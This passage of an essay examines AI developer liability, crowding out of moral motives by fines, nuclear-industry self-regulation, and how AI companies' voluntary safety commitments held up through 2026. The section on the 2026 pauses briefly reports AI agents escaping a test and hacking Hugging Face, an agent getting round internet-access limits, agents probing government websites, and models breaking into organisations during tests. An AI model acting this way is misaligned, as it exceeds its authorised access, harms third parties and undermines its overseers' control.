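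An AI developer is like the factory owner when it can build a precaution into its product, such as requiring a person's approval before files are deleted. It is closer to the mine owner when accidents depend on what customers do out of its sight. If developers had to pay for every loss, a hospital might be less careful and give an AI agent access to records that should have been kept separate. Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off despite the extra deaths because they had chosen to take more risks for higher earnings, but the hospital's patients would not have chosen the risk to their records.

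### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have never had to pay for all the harm that a major accident could do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for an accident to $560 million, of which private insurers would pay $60 million and the government the rest. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a common fund. If one reactor has a serious accident, every operator must now contribute up to a fixed amount for each reactor it runs. Together with private insurance, these contributions would provide about $16 billion. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others behave, as it would under Friedman's proposal for AI developers.

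In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, and insurers paid the public about $71 million. The owner lost a nearly new reactor and faced a clean-up that cost about $1 billion. Federal regulators also ordered other reactors of similar design to close temporarily for changes. Other operators could see that an accident at another company's plant might shut their own, and that liability to the public was a small part of what they stood to lose.

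By the end of that year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its inspection teams included engineers on loan from other operators. INPO graded each plant and disclosed the grades to the companies' chief executives at private meetings, where a bad grade embarrassed an executive in front of people he respected. The political scientist Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

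This peer pressure worked alongside money and regulation. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered their INPO grades when setting premiums. Regulators, unlike INPO, could close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained for years about poor management without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and senior executives left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

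Trout gives insurers much of the credit for the industry's later safety record. He reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold while each plant's output has risen. Insurers also recognized the danger unusually early. In the 1970s they expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the latest government report had estimated one per 20,000. But insurers, regulators and INPO were all demanding improvements at the same plants, so we can't tell from the overall record how much each contributed.

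AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to copy. Most American electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so one could teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers to it. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and some of what makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

### Fines that made parents later

The nuclear industry's experience suggests that money and professional pride can work together, but an experiment at day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, suggests that they can also conflict.

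Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They added the fine to the monthly bill of about $380 per child, and cancelled it in the seventeenth week. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published counts.

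| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | Start of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with a fine, and it stayed high for at least four weeks after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. The fine turned her time into something they could buy, and at a good price, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. If this explanation is right, the result is a case of crowding out.

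But the results would also make sense if the parents had been entirely selfish. Before the fine, a parent who was often late did not know what the centre might do, and it might have refused to keep the child. The small fine gave parents reason to think that nothing worse would happen. They became later over several weeks, as if they were testing this, and they would still have known it after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. If the selfish explanation is right, a small fixed penalty in an AI law could make even companies without a conscience behave worse, by showing them how little they have to fear.

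Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In a later online survey, people asked to imagine a similar situation said they would be late less often even with modest fines, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour, but the original study covered only ten centres in one city, which is a narrow basis for a general rule.

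A French town got the opposite result with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 municipal children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from an average of about 159 a month to 96, a drop of nearly 40%. Officials had consulted parents first and stressed the trouble lateness caused staff rather than its cost to the town. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall, and it cannot show which feature of the fine mattered most.

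### Paying a town to accept nuclear waste

In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee studied an offer of money rather than a fine. When Switzerland was looking for somewhere to store nuclear waste, the two economists asked residents of a possible site whether they would accept it. About half said yes, although most thought the site might be dangerous and would lower the value of their homes, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). Many apparently felt that the waste had to go somewhere and that they had obligations as citizens.

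The researchers then asked whether people would accept the site if the government paid each resident several thousand dollars a year. Support dropped to about a quarter. If the money had simply added to people's sense of duty, support should have increased. The sums were much larger than the day-care fine, so crowding out may not be limited to trivial amounts. However, the question was hypothetical, and some people may have taken a generous offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought.

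The British social scientist Richard Titmuss had made a similar claim about blood donors in 1970, arguing that paying them would undermine their sense of civic duty. Kenneth Arrow was among the economists who assumed that payment would simply add to altruism.

### When money weakens a motive and when it helps

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments on how incentives affect people's social motives. They found that incentives often weakened those motives (crowding out) and less often strengthened them (crowding in).

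They describe four ways in which an incentive can change motives. It can reveal what the person offering it thinks or wants, as when a manager who introduces fines shows that she does not trust her staff. It can suggest what behaviour is appropriate, so that people act as they would in a market. It can make people feel controlled, and so less willing to do something they would have done freely. Over time, it can change what people learn to value.

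In 2001 the Boston Fire Department ended unlimited paid sick leave and began docking the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 days. The number who called in sick at Christmas and New Year rose tenfold, and the department cancelled their holiday bonuses in response. The next year, firefighters took 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432 the year before. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that many were angry about the new system or had stopped working through minor illness and injury. The cancelled bonuses may also have contributed, so the limit was probably not the only cause.

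The earlier example of two developers shows when such an effect matters. A developer there is careful if

40w + t > 25,

where w is how much it counts each dollar of harm to outsiders and t is the charge for carelessness. If w is 0.7, the developer is careful without a charge, because 40 × 0.7 is 28. Suppose that a charge of 10 makes its managers feel that they have paid for the harm, and w drops to 0.3. The left side is then 12 + 10, or 22, so the charge has made a careful developer careless. A charge of more than 25 would keep it careful even if its conscience disappeared.

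If any charge at all causes crowding out, a very small charge may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar when they paid people to answer intelligence-test questions. People who received 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than people offered no payment per answer.

Crowding in is more likely when people see an incentive as support for a standard they already share. In some experiments, members of a group can pay to fine others who don't contribute to a common fund. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite these fines as a case where money and social motives can strengthen each other. INPO's grades worked similarly, since the pressure came from other operators.

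### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter draws a distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) that can help explain these results. A price is a payment for doing something the law allows, while a sanction is a penalty for doing something it forbids. A driver who pays for a parking space has done nothing wrong, but one who pays a fine for blocking a fire station has, and if he does it every day the city will tow his car.

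When a price goes up, people gradually buy less. A sanction makes breaking the rule suddenly more expensive than obeying it, so most people obey, and a small change in the penalty makes little difference. To set a price, lawmakers therefore have to know how much harm the conduct does, but they can let people decide how much of it is worth paying for. To set a sanction, they have to know which conduct is acceptable, but they can be less precise about the harm. For example, nobody can estimate accurately what criminals would do with a stolen AI model, but a regulator might know enough to say how securely a developer must store it.

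The Haifa centres called their charge a fine, but parents could treat it as a price because it was small and predictable and had no further consequences. In Asnières, the town told parents why lateness was wrong, and parents who were persistently late could lose their child's place. This made it harder to see the payment as permission to be late.

Negligence law had treated careless employers as wrongdoers. Workers' compensation laws deliberately replaced this with a set price for injuries, which employers owed even if they had done nothing wrong. This gave factory owners a reason to buy guards for their machines. But many roof falls in coal mines continued because paying compensation was cheaper than preventing them.

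A price is a good way to control harm when paying makes the harm acceptable and the payment covers all of it. In coal mining, the payment for a death was only a few years' wages. Some philosophers object to selling permission to harm people, whatever the price.

### Why companies may avoid doing the sums

A company charged for harm is supposed to compare the charge with the cost of preventing the harm, but American juries may punish a company for making that comparison.

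In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave nearly 500 people who were eligible for jury service invented cases about car companies that had not fixed a dangerous design. Participants tended to be more willing to award punitive damages, and to award larger amounts, when the company had weighed the cost of the repair against the value of the lives it would save. A company that had put a higher value on life could face a larger award, even though valuing lives more highly should lead it to spend more on safety. Participants may have started from the company's figure and gone higher to make the punishment hurt.

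In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion to six people who were burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire. The evidence included a 1973 memo in which an engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million cars to get about $2.40 a car. The judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

Jurors may object to these calculations because they see a dangerous defect as forbidden, while the company has treated it as something to pay for. The objection has some force when a company has put a low value on a life or counted only its own liability, but less when it has valued strangers' lives as government agencies do and found that a repair would cost far more than its benefits are worth. No company can remove every risk, so one that avoids the calculation still trades money against lives, but without knowing how much of either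 is involved.

This gives companies an incentive not to calculate the risk, or at least not to write the calculation down. In the earlier example of a delayed release, the developer could justify waiting because it had estimated a 2% chance of an accident that would do $20 billion of damage. If it released the model anyway and the accident happened, the victims' lawyers would seek that estimate to show that it had known the risk. A developer that had never made an estimate could say it had not known. Strict liability reduces this problem for ordinary damages, because the developer owes them regardless of what it knew, but punitive damages can still depend on the company's state of mind.

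Lawmakers could require every frontier developer to assess the risk before release. A developer would then no longer look unusually cold for having an assessment, and lacking one would count against it. Developers would still have a reason to choose optimistic figures, so someone outside the company would need to check them.

### Whether AI companies would react in the same way

Most of this evidence on motives concerns individuals. The parents in Haifa paid small fines with their own money and did not risk being replaced for it. An AI company faces much larger sums, has lawyers and accountants who already treat many penalties as costs, and answers to investors. Kranton (2017) warns in *The Devil is in the Details* that the mechanisms behind crowding out remain largely hidden, and that people in different societies attach different meanings to money. It is therefore risky to assume that the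 day-care result applies to AI companies.

But organisations sometimes respond badly to fines. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite a Norwegian policy that imposed fines to shorten hospital stays, after which stays became longer. In England, a policy that appealed to hospital managers' pride and shame greatly shortened stays. These cases tell us more about how a company might respond than the day-care study does, but hospitals in both countries are mostly public and have no shareholders who want a return.

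Anyone who agrees with Armstrong that profit always wins has little reason to worry about crowding out, since a company that cares only about profit has no moral motive to lose. The worry is serious only if some executives and researchers are already more careful than their incentives require. Even then, the company pays the charge, not its staff. A safety researcher who reports a flaw because she is worried about the people it could hurt may be glad that her employer now has a financial reason to listen. She might feel differently if the company began paying her for each flaw she found.

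Investors may also make crowding in more likely. A chief executive who wants to delay a release for moral reasons has to persuade shareholders to give up revenue. If the law would make the company pay for an accident, she can give them a financial reason to delay, which would make it easier for her to act on her conscience.

The size of the charge matters most. If a developer can afford to pay for an accident, a court can set damages high enough to make care worthwhile, whatever happens to the developer's conscience. A court cannot do this for a catastrophe, because the developer could not afford the damages. In Baker's example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the developer bears only 8% of the expected harm. In the two-developer example, 8% of the harm would be a charge of 3.2, but a developer with no conscience is careful only if the charge is more than 25. A developer with w at 0.6 would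 still be careful, since 24 + 3.2 is more than 25. But if the charge reduced w to 0.5, the total would drop to 23.2 and the developer would become careless.

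## Voluntary safety commitments and how they have held

Liability does not make developers careful enough when damages are too large for them to pay, so the additional care has to come from regulators or from the companies themselves. Since 2023, AI companies have promised to test their models, to spend money on safety and, in a few cases, to stop building a model they cannot make safe. They have kept some of these promises and broken or withdrawn others.

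### How a promise can bind a company without a law

A published safety policy sets out what a company will do if its models become dangerous in some particular way. Managers write it before they know what they will have to give up to follow it. Later, employees can quote it to a manager who wants to ignore it, and outsiders can compare it with what the company did. Both are hard to do if the policy only promises to take safety seriously.

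A company's charter can give its directors more freedom to put safety first. In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who turn down a very generous takeover bid. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic and OpenAI are instead public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

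The directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public's is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and judges accept almost any well-informed decision by directors who had no personal stake in it. Someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue on the ground that the directors neglected the public interest. Anthropic concedes much of this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it explains that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

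Employees can pressure a company by threatening to leave. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

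Employees who leave can also start a competitor. Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they said they wanted to build a company that put safety first.

Public stigma affects companies through other people's choices. Customers may avoid a company they think is reckless, talented people may refuse to work there, and politicians may find it an easy target. Stigma can also affect executives directly, as the nuclear industry's private grading meetings did, because most people dislike feeling ashamed in front of their peers.

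### Promises to spend, to stop and to report

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team that would use it. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20% (Jeremy Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*).

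OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. That explains why the team closed, but not why it had lacked computing power before then. The pledge would have been hardest to keep at the start, when safety researchers and product teams wanted the same scarce chips, and easier as OpenAI's computing power grew. If that power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 2% of the total two years later.

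In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that it publishes and grades itself against. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now pause only if it were leading the field and the risk of catastrophe were material.

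Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is a moral argument, and it could be correct. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, although it could then still hope that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules. Meanwhile, the cost of keeping the promise had grown. By the end of May 2026, investors valued the company at $965 billion, more than 200 times its value when it made the promise. Fear for the world and fear of losing market share would both have been reasons to change the policy, so we cannot infer from the change which was stronger.

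The new conditions make a pause least likely when the race is closest. If Anthropic is level with its competitors or slightly behind, it could judge a risk to be catastrophic and still have no commitment to pause. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead in paid AI models for long, so Anthropic may often be in that position.

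Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments negotiated by the White House, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide they wrote for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

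Because the researchers scored only public information, a zero could mean that a company had poor security or that it had good security and did not disclose it. Secrecy about defences is sometimes sensible. But if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise, they cannot punish it for a breach, and the promise puts little pressure on the company.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks that included the level of risk at which they would not develop or release a model. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly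 any company had specified how capable a model would have to become before the company would pause.

This study measures how good the frameworks are, not whether companies obey them. Together, though, the two studies suggest that companies more readily keep promises that are cheap and easy to check. Publishing a document costs little, and anyone can see whether it exists. Many companies avoided naming a point at which they would stop, a commitment that could cost billions.

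### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back valuable work. On 21 July, OpenAI said that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

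OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. It stopped other training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in its extra safeguards. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to an agent that had got round limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

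All of these decisions could have protected OpenAI as well as the public. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. Customers would also hesitate to give their files to an agent that exceeds its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. But Mowshowitz judged in late October that Anthropic clearly had the best model and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI was therefore holding back while it was behind, when delay usually hurts a company most.

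In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. It also took engineers off other work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have ruined the sale. It was already facing a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accused it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

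A pause after an accident is weak evidence of motive because the accident both shows that the danger to outsiders is greater than the company thought and increases what another accident would cost the company. Suppose a pause costs $100 million. A company that cares only about its own losses might have expected to lose $60 million by continuing, and now expects to lose $120 million, so it pauses. Another company has no legal worries but counts each dollar of harm to outsiders as 30 cents of its own. The harm it expects rises from $200 million to $400 million, which it counts as a rise from $60 million to $120 million, so it also pauses.

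Restraint is more informative when no recent accident prompted it. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If a company keeps quiet about a delay, it is probably not seeking praise. But security also protects the company's property, since a model is expensive to create and a thief could copy it.

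Anthropic's best claim to have acted on conscience may be its earlier decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude. *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a Time profile (Perrigo, 2024), reports that the company had finished training a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back to do more safety work and because it worried about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. No court or customer was making Anthropic wait, but its managers could not have known how popular chatbots would be, so they may not have realised how much they were giving up.

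In 2026 Anthropic also refused the Trump administration's demand that it remove restrictions on its models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Fear of the law cannot explain the decision, because the government was punishing the company for keeping the restrictions. Concern for its reputation might, since the refusal could have impressed customers and recruits who were choosing between AI companies. If the decision was a sacrifice, it did not stop the company from growing, as revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of the year.

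### Asking everyone to slow down

A developer that wants to be careful but fears falling behind can ask its competitors to slow down too. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed the first documents for a share sale. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that three days later, Anthropic's research institute argued that the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI. Anthropic did not have to give up anything immediately to keep that option open.

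Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought a delay of even a year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but did not commit to slowing down alone. Ten days later it released a new version of Opus, one of its main models.

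Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and matched the promise on evaluators, while Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That delay weakens the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, although Meta may also have been avoiding an embarrassing release.

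Amodei could have had commercial reasons for writing the essay. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, and a company that has fallen behind benefits when everybody slows down. But it was odd to call for slower progress just before asking investors to fund fast growth. Neither point settles his motive, and the promise about evaluators will be better evidence of it once they find a problem Anthropic would rather not fix.

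Employees made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Such a letter puts pressure on an employer if employees who support it might resign. It is weaker evidence of their willingness to make sacrifices when their chief executive agrees with them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, made a larger sacrifice for his views by leaving Anthropic before his shares vested.

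On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Donald Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

He may be right, but a promise is morally binding only as far as its terms are definite, and "auditor" can mean anything from a team with access to every model to a firm that checks whether the paperwork exists. Signing required little of companies that already had safety staff and board committees, while refusing would have offended the president. The president also promised that day never to "stifle" AI, so the companies have little reason to expect him to punish a breach.

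### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale. Companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face expensive lawsuits, which makes the document useful evidence but also encourages companies to list everything that could go wrong. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that risks took up about 80 of the 261 main pages in a draft, compared with 48 for the description of the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Anthropic's warnings are unusually frank, but they also protect it from shareholders who might later claim they were not told about the risks.

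Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. But it also described safety work as "resource-intensive", with uncertain returns, and said that its precautions could slow it relative to less cautious competitors. It warned that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when that hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If the market always rewarded safety, Anthropic would need neither that warning nor a special charter.

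The prospectus included no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said earlier that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the company itself decided what counted as safety work.

Anthropic also promised investors little restraint. Mowshowitz reads the document as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei went much further on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he said "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident that they are safe. He added that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

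If Amodei meant that Anthropic would wait even while its rivals went ahead, he was restoring something close to the promise the company had dropped in February. That position could be tested soon. In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety requirements under its policy (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

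### Whether a charter can survive investors

Anthropic designed its ownership to keep investors from taking control. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, and its trustees are not supposed to have any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so people who bought shares in November cannot outvote them. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that these shareholders have to trust the founders to always do the right thing.

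The public has to trust the founders too. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which may reassure people who suspect them of greed. But they still have an interest in a high share price, because it means more money for causes they care about.

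The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) explain why control matters in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They describe an "amoral drift" in which a company with many small, well-meaning owners ends up behaving as if none of them had a conscience. Suppose a shareholder would give up $5,000 to stop her company closing its safety team if the decision were hers alone. A buyer who plans to close the team offers her $1,000 more than her shares are worth. If her choice has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding whether the takeover succeeds, refusing means giving up $1,000 for a benefit she values at 50 cents. She sells, and so do thousands of others who feel the same way.

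In 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted overwhelmingly to write social and environmental goals into its charter. Less than a year later, after investment funds complained about its share price, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the change. The goals stayed in the charter. Danone had no controlling shareholder who could protect Faber, whereas Anthropic's founders could block a hostile takeover.

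OpenAI's experience suggests that investors can get their way without voting control. In November 2023 a non-profit board with a duty to humanity, and none to investors, still controlled the company. The board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, though they may also have thought that the board was wrong, especially as it explained so little. Whatever their motives, the threat to leave helped them defeat the board responsible for the company's mission, although such threats are supposed to help staff hold a company to its mission.

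Anthropic's investors could exert similar pressure because the company needs money. According to Rijo, it has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It had about $131 billion on hand in June and received about $79 billion from the share sale, together less than a quarter of that amount. The rest has to come from sales or new investors. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, and that it must pay for much of the computing power whatever happens to its business. During a long pause, it could be paying for computers it had promised not to use.

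Although Anthropic's charter allows it to stop, its contracts make stopping much more expensive. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the power to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Nobody knows yet. Few public benefit corporations have traded shares, and Anthropic is far larger than earlier ones such as the eyewear company Warby Parker. Investors paid more for its shares than the company had proposed, despite the warnings. Some may admire its purpose, and others may doubt that it will ever cost them much.

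### When moral pressure becomes a cost

Someone who thinks that only money moves companies can still explain why moral pressure sometimes works: it creates financial costs. Google may have given up Project Maven to protect its ability to hire. Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI, so OpenAI's treatment of its safety team helped a competitor. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic describes its mission as an advantage in recruitment and warns that drifting away from it could damage the culture behind its success. On this view, stigma works like the charge in the earlier example of two developers, and could make even a company that cares only about money act carefully.

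This reply is largely correct about how the pressure reaches a company, but that pressure exists only because researchers, customers and voters think recklessness is wrong. A company may therefore treat safety as an economic requirement because other people treat it as a duty, and moral argument is one way to create that requirement.

Stigma is a much less accurate penalty than a well-designed fine, however. It depends on what people notice, so a frightening chatbot conversation can damage a company's reputation more than a serious security weakness. It has little effect on a developer whose employees and customers do not care. It can also fade, as it did at Google, while the danger remains.

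Criticism falls most heavily on companies that have made promises. When Anthropic weakened its policy, critics could quote the sentence it had removed. A developer that had never promised to pause attracted no comparable criticism because it had nothing to withdraw, even though it was no more willing to stop. If critics punish broken promises more severely than the refusal to make any, companies will learn to promise less, for example by replacing a commitment to stop with goals they grade themselves.

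## Safety as a duty owed to the people put at risk

A developer may have a duty to pause even if it has never promised to, because the people it endangers have a claim on it. On this view, safety is a duty owed to those people, rather than a cost to optimise or an ideal to pursue.

1. People have a claim that others should not expose them to serious risk without their consent or an adequate justification.
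2. Building dangerous AI exposes people to serious risk, and they have not consented.
3. A developer's expected profit is not an adequate justification.
4. So the developer must reduce the risk until it can justify what remains, or stop.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save his passengers five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. An AI company can offer much more than five minutes, but it is risking eight billion lives. Unlike the driver, it does not ask the people it puts at risk for their consent, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of killing them.

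Many people, including some AI researchers, dispute the second premise, which is a factual claim, but senior staff at the companies accept it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A company whose own experts think this can hardly say it had no reason to believe it was endangering anyone.

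### Which risks people may impose

If the first premise were absolute, nobody could drive, since every journey puts pedestrians in some danger. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. The argument therefore needs a way to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as boundaries that others may not cross without consent, but he found no natural point at which a small probability of crossing one becomes a violation. He then asked why people should not be allowed to cross any boundary they like, provided they compensate the victim. One of his answers was that compensation only returns the victim to where he started, so the person who crossed the boundary keeps all the gain. If that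 person had needed consent, he would have had to bargain for it, and the victim could have asked for a share. Nozick also argued that allowing such crossings would cause fear. If anyone could break your arm and pay for it, you would live in dread of it, and nobody would compensate you for the dread if your arm was never broken.

Nozick concluded that people may forbid some risky activities but sometimes owe compensation for doing so. If they stop a man with epilepsy from driving, they must make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary part of life. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on an unwilling person or using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. A frontier developer is much more like the manufacturer than the driver, so on Nozick's principle a government that stopped a dangerous training run would not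 owe the company its lost profits.

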